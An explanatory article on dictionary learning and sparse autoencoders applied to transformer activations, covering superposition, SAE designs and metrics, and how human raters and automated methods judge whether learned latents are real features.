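# Dictionary learning on transformer activations and how to tell whether the features it finds are real

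## What dictionary learning does and what it would mean for a feature to be real

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that write vectors as sums of a few elements from a large set, which is itself learned from the data. Over the past five years, researchers have applied it to the internal activations of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They hope that the learned elements match the units in which the network represents its input, which are called features. The method returns thousands or millions of candidates, and many look sensible, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. But nobody has a list of a language model's features to check them against, so looking sensible is not enough to show that a candidate is a feature.

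### Neurons, features and superposition

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, passes each token's vector separately through a row of hidden units called neurons. An activation is the vector that the transformer holds at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, a residual stream activation has 512 entries.

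Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to interpret single coordinates in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble these coordinates with an invertible linear map and undo the map in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but its coordinates would be entirely different.

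One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly active too. Interference is less of a problem if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in a toy network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When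 each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features that are each either 0 or 1 are stored in a single number, the first minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the reading recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. That figure depends on the nonlinear step of checking the sign, because a purely linear reading recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

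Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without it. For example, if two neurons represent two features at right angles to each other, but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

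### From activation to latents and back

Suppose all the same that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions. Dictionary learning then looks for those directions by writing every activation x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a learned direction of length one, and zᵢ is how strongly that direction is present. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Each direction together with its value is called a latent, because calling it a feature would assume that it is real. A useful dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, and only a few have nonzero values on any one token.

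The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. Its encoder computes the latents from the activation:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + a)

W is a learned matrix, a is a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions to give the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the following loss small on average over a large number of activations:

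loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty (the L1 norm), whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by halving every zᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, without becoming any sparser.

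Shi and colleagues discuss three unit directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). To show the steps in a small example, let the rows of W be the same three directions, the offset be b = (1, 1), every encoder bias be −0.1, and the activation be x = (3.0, 1.3).

1. Subtracting the offset leaves (2.0, 0.3).
2. The products with the three directions are 2.0, −0.74 and −1.26. Adding the bias gives 1.9, −0.84 and −1.36.
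3. ReLU removes the negative values, so z = (1.9, 0, 0). One latent is active.
4. The reconstruction is (1, 1) + 1.9 × (1, 0) = (2.9, 1.0).
5. The error is (0.1, 0.3), which squares and sums to 0.10. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.38, and the loss is 0.48.

The exact length of the activation along d₁ was 2.0, and a latent value of 2.0 would have rebuilt x slightly better, but its loss would have been higher, at 0.09 + 0.40 = 0.49. The penalty therefore biases latent values slightly downward, which is called shrinkage. The directions also interfere with each other. If the first two are both present with strength 1, they sum to (0.5, 0.87), and this encoder returns 0.4 for each. If all three are present equally, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty activation.

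Later designs mostly change how the SAE decides which latents may fire. The ReLU version with its L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly and suffers from shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the k largest latents on each token, so the researcher sets the number directly. In the example, with k = 1 and no bias, it would have kept the full 2.0. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. It also penalises the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient. Matryoshka SAEs keep the BatchTopK rule but change the training target. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must each larger group containing them, up to the full dictionary. The aim is to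 keep the early latents general and so prevent absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one, and the general one doesn't fire where it should. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, Shi and colleagues report that this cut absorption among latents for the first letter of a word from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

### The routine measures

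Nearly every SAE paper reports the same few numbers.

- **L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. In the example it is 1.
- **Explained variance** is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces: one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations around their mean.
- **Dead latents** are latents that never fire over a large sample of text. Shi and colleagues cite a rate of up to 90% in very wide dictionaries without countermeasures. An auxiliary loss and a better initialisation brought it down to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.
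- **Loss recovered** measures what happens to the language model when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 4.0 with the layer's output set to zero, and 3.21 with the reconstruction in its place, the SAE has recovered 79% of the loss.

That last percentage is the real figure for the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, reached 94.5%. They advise treating both numbers with great caution, since they expect each further percent to need more and more features. The score also depends on the baseline. Some researchers set the layer to zero and others set it to its mean, so their scores are not comparable.

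Explained variance can also mislead, because it weights a direction by how much it varies, whether or not that variation affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe a case where an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while a variant trained on the model's later activations and its output used two. Disrupting the direction after the first token barely changed the model's predictions.

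Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single score they could use to judge whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information in the autoencoder and its data, generally failed to track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. They instead used a mix of inspection, firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models.

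### A short history

The idea is older than deep learning. From the 1960s on, neuroscientists proposed that brains represent the world with only a few units active at a time. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned elements, which resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Signal processing researchers developed the same mathematics in parallel. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a modern algorithm for this old problem, with network activations as the signal.

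Olshausen also helped bring the method to transformers, as a co-author of *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). Yun, Chen and colleagues built on earlier work on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems assigned to words. That work had split "apple" into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT" and 0.42 "other". They assumed that the vectors inside BERT, a 12-layer transformer, split up in the same way, and learned one non-negative dictionary for all its layers. One of the directions picked out "left" in the sense of "departed", a reading they checked against a hand-annotated corpus.

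They still ran an optimisation for each vector to find its coefficients. SAEs replace that search with a single pass through the encoder, which takes little enough compute to run on billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also chose the weaker method because a powerful solver might find structure that the network itself cannot read. An SAE encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it can extract roughly what the next layer could.

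Later work followed two papers from the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of two small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Within a year there were much larger dictionaries, including one of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of them live, and one of 16 million for GPT-4. Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs, used more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3. Its makers warned that many latents probably overlap, and that finding 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

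### Four things "real" can mean

Much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from people using the same word for different claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four of these claims.

- **Recovery**: the dictionary contains the directions that actually generated the activations.
- **Description**: what people say about the latent is accurate, so that it predicts where the latent fires and where it stays silent.
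- **Use**: the model draws on the latent in its own computation.
- **Usefulness**: the latent helps with some task, such as classifying text or steering the model's output.

An SAE trained on the activations of a model that reads film reviews might have a latent that somebody has labelled "negative sentiment". If the latent's direction is exactly one of those from which the network builds its activations, recovery holds. The label may still be wrong, because the latent may fire on any passage that expresses a judgement, and the examples the labeller looked at may all have come from bad reviews. An earlier layer may also have written the direction without any later layer reading it, and an ordinary classifier may sort reviews better than the latent does.

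A network might represent anger, boredom and disappointment as three separate directions, while a small dictionary has room for only one latent to cover all three. That latent fires only on negative text, so "negative text" describes it accurately. But it doesn't match any direction in the network, later layers may not use any of the three directions, and a film studio couldn't use it to find out whether its audience was angry or bored.

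A model can also use a latent that fails the other criteria for a real feature. Suppose the latent's direction lies halfway between negative sentiment and quoted speech. Later layers read along it, and removing it shifts the star rating that the model predicts. But the label fits only half of the text on which the latent fires, the direction is a mixture, and turning it up to make a review gloomier also adds many quotation marks.

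A latent can work for steering and for nothing else. An example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, adapted here to sentiment, uses an activation with three numbers. The first registers sentiment, but later layers don't use it. The second can affect the output but stays at zero on ordinary text. The third carries the sentiment that the model uses, and the output is the sum of the second and third. A negative review gives (2, 0, 1) and output 1; a neutral one gives (0, 0, 0) and output 0. Suppose a latent's direction points equally along the first two numbers, and we copy its value from the negative review into the neutral one. The neutral activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output becomes 1, the same as for the negative review. The edit changed the output through the second number, which the unedited model never uses on ordinary text, and left the third unchanged. The label "sentiment" still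 fits the latent, because its value follows sentiment. If the first number instead registered the word "refund", which merely tends to appear in bad reviews in this collection, the label would be wrong too, but steering would work exactly as before.

Whether a feature is useful depends on the task. Information about which language a text is in helps someone who wants to control the language of a model's answers, but gets in the way of someone searching for documents across languages. The claim that a model uses a feature can be stronger or weaker. Shi and colleagues distinguish a reconstruction that preserves the model's behaviour, an intervention that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and an account that predicts what the model will do in cases the account was not fitted to. The last is a far stronger result than the first, and papers that say a model "uses" a feature do not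 always specify which of these they have shown.

### Why there is no answer key

Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features", and they want a dictionary that contains a close match for each one. Recovery is easy to check on artificial data, because the researcher chose the feature directions. A language model's designers choose its architecture, training text and training objective, but any feature directions result from optimisation.

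We can read every weight and activation of an open model, but without strong assumptions, these don't determine a unique way to divide the activations into features. In the plane with three directions, the point (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of d₁ and d₂, but it is also a single step along a fourth direction. In the toy setting, we can look up which of the two produced the point. In a language model, the answer we get depends on the SAE's penalty, its width and its assumption that features are straight directions, all of which are part of the method. Width alone affects which latents we find. When Bricken and colleagues went from 512 latents to 4,096 and then to 16,384 on the same model, the number of latents for base64, a way of encoding data as text, went from one to three to many more.

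Even full knowledge of the network would not settle whether a feature is real without a definition of "feature", and the field has several. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and causally affect its expression. By that standard, a direction that no later part of the network uses is not a feature, even if a dictionary recovers it exactly.

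Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would return and smaller dictionaries summarise. They are agnostic about whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also worry that, because activations reflect the text as well as the model, a latent for Arabic script might exist only because Arabic script looks like nothing else in the data. They answer this in part by pointing out that the SAE is fitted only to the activations, without information about how the rest of the network uses them. If a latent that fires on Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely to come next, that effect cannot have come from the fit.

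## Human ratings of features

The most direct way to judge a latent is to read the passages it fires on and look for what they have in common. People have rated latents this way since the earliest dictionaries for transformers. The results depend heavily on which passages the raters read.

### Reading the strongest examples

Yun and colleagues read, in context, the words that most strongly activated each direction in their BERT dictionary and wrote down a pattern. For ten directions they also counted how many of the top 200 words fitted the pattern at four of BERT's layers. For the direction labelled "something unfortunate happened", 94% fitted at layer 4 and all did from layer 6 on. Another direction responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "83 °F (28 °C)". None of its top words fitted at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. A direction for institutions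 followed by their abbreviations reached only 63%.

These counts don't show how often a pattern occurs while its direction is weak or absent. The test on the word "left" is more informative. Yun and colleagues collected the sentences containing "left" in the Brown corpus, where annotators had marked every word's part of speech. They then tried to separate the verb from all other uses by the strength of one direction at layer 4. Of the uses this classifier labeled as verbs, 97.2% were verbs, and it found 95.8% of all the verbs, for an F1 score of 96.5. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3. The comparison favors the dictionary, because the classifier had to handle only one word and the tagger handles all of them. But the description did hold on sentences that nobody had picked for their high values.

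They also wrote test sentences. One direction seemed to respond to strings of adjectives, and had a value of 9.5 on a review that called an album's songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly". Deleting three of those adjectives lowered the value to 7.8. Replacing the original adjectives with negative ones gave 8.2, and replacing them with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic" gave 6.2. The short list of emphatic adjectives scored higher than the longer list of neutral ones, which suggests that the direction responds to the opinionated tone of reviews as well as the grammar. The label "consecutive adjective" omits the tone. Tone and grammar occur together in the top examples, so reading those examples can't separate their effects.

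### The interpretability illusion

Top examples can be much more misleading than this. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, using several collections of text. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date and reported an event. In the top sentences from novels, characters were pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these sets would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the labels from different sets would have had nothing in common.

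To find out how common this is, the team read the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are not expected to mean anything. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

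Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours, so they tend to share a subject. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest out in a given direction differs between collections. Outliers add to the effect. For example, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences. They also attribute it partly to differences between annotators, who found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction on average.

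The study examined neurons and random directions, using one vector per sentence. SAE latents may be less prone to the problem because they are inactive on most text. But the strongest examples of any direction are likely to resemble one another, so a shared theme among ten of them is weak evidence that the direction is a real feature.

### Sampling the whole range

Bricken and colleagues designed their rating study with this weakness in mind. They had noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing until one reads the weaker examples, so they divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from these. They scored each interval separately against a single interpretation of the whole unit. The rubric has five scored items.

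| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the tokens on which the unit fires | 0–5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the next tokens that the unit makes more likely | 0–3 |
| If some of those next tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

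The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its next tokens can't get the extra point. One rater, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

The gap is too wide to be noise, but the absolute scores are harder to interpret. Jermyn was blinded, but he was also an author of the paper and had helped write the rubric. The team considered a score above 8 "quite interpretable", a judgment they called very subjective. A vague interpretation that fits everything can still score 11 without earning any points for specificity.

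Interpretations fit examples from weaker activation intervals less well than those from stronger ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the one they hoped to find. The latent would then respond weakly to neighbouring features and strongly only to its own, so its top examples would show a single feature while its weaker ones would show a mixture.

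Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, found the same decline with a test that needs no description of the latent. A person sees four short passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and must pick out the intruder. The four come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. On 105 latents from a small model, Paulo and Belrose picked correctly 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With the strongest examples they reached 78%. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. A latent can score well on this test if its pattern is easy to see but hard to put into words. The test is also fairly lenient, since the intruder is usually about something else entirely and noticing a broad theme in the other four is enough to identify it.

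Sampling the whole range cannot reveal a pattern that is missing from the rater's text. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B for which Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, offered 45 examples, mostly of the word "the". The researchers ran nearly every token in the model's vocabulary through the latent, one at a time. It fired on 22 of them, including "inthe" and the Italian "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all mean "in the". None of the 22 appeared in the 45 examples, so a rater who read every example would still have missed the pattern. This case supports Bolukbasi and colleagues' recommendation to test an interpretation on several collections of text.

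### Checking a description by rule

For a few latents, a computed rule can replace the reader and check millions of tokens. Arabic script has its own blocks of character codes, so Bricken and colleagues could give every string s a score:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The score is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. They call such a score a proxy and use it to test the latent's specificity and sensitivity. They use "specificity" to mean that the text is usually Arabic script when the latent fires. Sensitivity means that the latent usually fires on Arabic script.

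Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, about 620 times its base rate. Suppose the latent fires on 1,000 tokens in a million. It would then fire on 810 of the 1,300 Arabic tokens, miss the other 490, and fire on 190 tokens of other text. If the latent and the proxy were both on-off signals, their correlation would be 0.71. The measured correlation, which also reflects how strongly the latent fires, was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. A latent can therefore have a correlation this high and still miss more than a third of Arabic tokens.

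The latent's activations on non-Arabic text are mostly weak. Arabic script accounts for only 25% of the tokens on which the latent is barely active, but 98% of those where its value exceeds 5. The latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic latent did. When the tokenizer splits a character in two, this latent fires on the last piece and a different one fires on the first. "Arabic script" is therefore a good description of the text on which the latent fires, but several latents divide that text between them.

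The same test gave correlations of 0.8 for a DNA latent, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the proxies. The DNA rule rejects sequences that contain spaces, and the base64 rule accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. These explanations are plausible, but the team found them after looking at the disagreements, and a description revised to fit each exception becomes hard to refute. A stricter test would fix the corrected rule and apply it to new text. The team also chose these latents because rules for them were easy to write. Nobody has a simple rule for text about fantasy games, another of their examples, so most latents still require a human reader.

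### How far raters agree

If a description reflects the latent rather than the reader's imagination, different readers should reach similar judgements. Few studies have checked whether they do. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 latents per SAE together, so there were no independent judgements to compare. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger blinded study of a new SAE design, with five raters for one model and seven for another. The raters answered yes, maybe or no to whether a latent was interpretable. With these answers counted as 2, 1 and 0, the new design scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Each of the 342 latents had only one rater, so this study could not measure agreement between raters either.

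In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) collected 405 ratings from five people across 81 SAEs, using examples from the full activation range. Three SAE designs received similar ratings. Without a measure of agreement between raters, it is hard to know whether the designs are equally interpretable or the ratings are too noisy to show a difference.

Two studies from 2026, each with two raters and 40 latents, report agreement between people. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.87 between two people's accuracy at spotting intruders, but the scores were coarse because there were only three to five questions per latent. Liu and colleagues asked two blinded researchers to rate the plausibility of descriptions written by an AI agent, each linking the text that activates a latent to the words it promotes. On a five-point scale, the two researchers' ratings were within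 one point of each other 92.5% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.865. Liu and colleagues deliberately included descriptions with low, middling and high automated scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

Agreement was lower on the harder question of whether the activating text and the promoted words express the same concept, different but connected concepts, or unconnected ones. The raters chose the same answer for 70% of latents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.576. This implies that they would have agreed on about 29% of latents by chance, since kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.70 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29).

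Other recent studies, such as *C²R* (2026) and *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), compare people with a language model instead of with each other. There is therefore very little evidence about how well people agree, and most of the raters were authors or close colleagues. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked "crowdworkers" to score latents from 0 to 100, but even these raters came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They gave randomly chosen latents an average of 52.8. Work on image models has done more to recruit outsiders. To reduce author bias, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used 16 students without specialist knowledge.

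Most studies now leave the rating to language models, largely because human rating is slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), also on image models, participants took 25 minutes on average to explain two latents and predict their activations. At that pace, one person would need about 850 hours for a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

### What a good rating leaves open

A high rating suggests that a latent has a consistent description, at least on the text the rater saw, but other latents may share that description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 latents that people had labelled for *Sparse Feature Circuits* and finds only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" alone covers 101 latents. Some of this repetition is harmless, since the latents come from two models and 18 layers, and several layers may well carry the same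 information. But the labels average three words, and of the 70 that came with notes, more than half were qualified in those notes with words such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

Reading passages also cannot establish that the model uses the latent, which might reflect only the text. The rubric of Bricken and colleagues includes points for the next tokens that a latent promotes, but those points are a minority of the total. What a latent promotes can differ from what activates it, so a rater who reads only the activating text may describe it perfectly and still be wrong about what the latent does. Liu and colleagues had a language model compare the two for latents with reliable descriptions of both, and it judged that they were different concepts in 70.7% of cases.

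## Automated descriptions, scores and benchmark suites

A language model can do a human rater's job of reading the passages on which a latent fires and guessing the pattern. It can then test its guess on new passages. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure for neurons. They had GPT-4 write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and only about 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Researchers now use the same procedure on SAE latents.

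### Writing the description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version that works as follows.

1. Run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it. Mark the tokens on which it fires and list its values there.
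3. Ask a language model (they used Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give a language model the description and a fresh set of passages, and measure how well it predicts where the latent fires.

Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents. The procedure can describe only latents that fire on the sampled text. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on the 10 million tokens sampled. With text closer to the SAE's training data, that figure fell to 1%.

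The choice of the 40 passages also affects the description. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers (things that separate or protect), while examples from the whole activation range led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader description was right on 93% of test passages and the narrower one on 74%. For another latent, the strongest examples led to a description about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate, while examples from the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that did little better than guessing. A low score can therefore mean either that the latent has no clear pattern or that the description failed to capture it.

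### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

There are three main ways to score a description. Suppose it reads "positions in American football".

- **Simulation**: the scoring model predicts the latent's value on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.
- **Detection**: the model sees whole passages without marks and says which of them activate the latent. It should pick a passage about a tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.
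- **Fuzzing**: the model sees passages with some tokens marked, and says whether the marks are in the right place. It should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about".

Bills and colleagues used simulation. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing for SAE latents. These latents are inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in their values comes from whether they activate at all. Detection and fuzzing are also cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by simulation.

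The three scores can differ widely for the same description. One latent fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A model can easily recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but almost any passage contains a linking verb, so the description doesn't help the model identify which passages activate the latent. Another description, of web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation requires the model to predict which parts of the address activate the latent.

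Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automated scores are therefore a reasonable substitute for human ratings on average, but much less reliable for any single latent.

### The base-rate problem

Paulo and colleagues test each description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. This balance makes the test efficient, but it doesn't reflect how rarely latents fire. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of a million tokens, and its description correctly predicts 90% of those firings but also wrongly predicts firing on 10% of the silent tokens. The description would then produce 900 correct predictions of firing and 99,900 false alarms.

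| | Balanced test | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the latent fires | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hits (90%) | 90 | 900 |
| Cases where the latent is silent | 100 | 999,000 |
| False alarms (10%) | 10 | 99,900 |
| Share of predicted firings that are right | 90% | 0.9% |

The description scores 90% on the balanced test, yet fewer than 1 in 100 of its predicted firings are right on ordinary text. In general, if the latent fires in a share p of cases, and the description has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of predicted firings that are right (the precision) is

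precision = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

For half of the predictions to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. A test with 100 silent cases can't measure a rate that low. Even a description with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors on those 100 cases, and its precision on the million tokens would be only 8%.

The problem is milder for whole passages, because a 32-token passage gives the latent 32 chances to fire. If firings were independent, about 3% of passages would contain at least one, and the original description's precision would be 23%. But Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data.

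Low precision also affects descriptions that score very well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions from the OpenAI study as predictions of when neurons fire. Even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 scored as best explained, the precision was only 0.64. Precision matters a great deal for claiming that a latent represents a concept or for replacing the latent with its description, but less for working out what a latent means when it fires. Paulo and Belrose mention that their own earlier attempt to run a model with predicted latent values in place of the real ones had mostly negative results.

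Random silent passages are also too easy to reject. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't", and its description is "the word stop". The description is wrong about most uses of the word, but 100 random passages will rarely include one, so the description could still score almost perfectly. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the silent passages from text that activates latents with similar directions. They cite work in which a significant share of existing descriptions could not distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

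### Specificity ratings

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, concentrating on passages where a latent fires. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a latent's description fits such passages, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the activating text). The model rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure.

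As in the human ratings, the descriptions fitted strong activations better than weak ones. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues are not too worried, because the largest activations have the most influence on the model. But they chose these four latents because they were easy to describe, so the result doesn't show how specific a typical latent is.

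A description can get a high specificity rating even if it is too broad. A latent that fired only on the Eiffel Tower could do well with the description "famous landmarks". To detect this, one must also measure the latent's sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires when the described concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring sensitivity at scale because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias.

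They did check some latents by hand. The Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A latent for code errors fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero.

### Testing sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated this kind of check. They showed 15 passages on which a latent fires to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They left the latent's description out of the prompt. In early trials, including it made the new text less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

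They applied the test to 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents. Most did well. However, of the 1,347 that seemed easy to describe, with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages that should have activated them, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the new passages fitted the pattern. They gave annotators 62 passages that had not activated the latent, mixed with passages that had and with unrelated text, without saying which were which. The annotators judged 79% of the 62 passages to be indistinguishable from the latent's activating text, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. Some of the latents may have arbitrary gaps in when they fire, for example because of absorption. Others may follow a narrower pattern that neither the annotators nor the language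 model noticed. In either case, the obvious label incorrectly describes when the latent fires.

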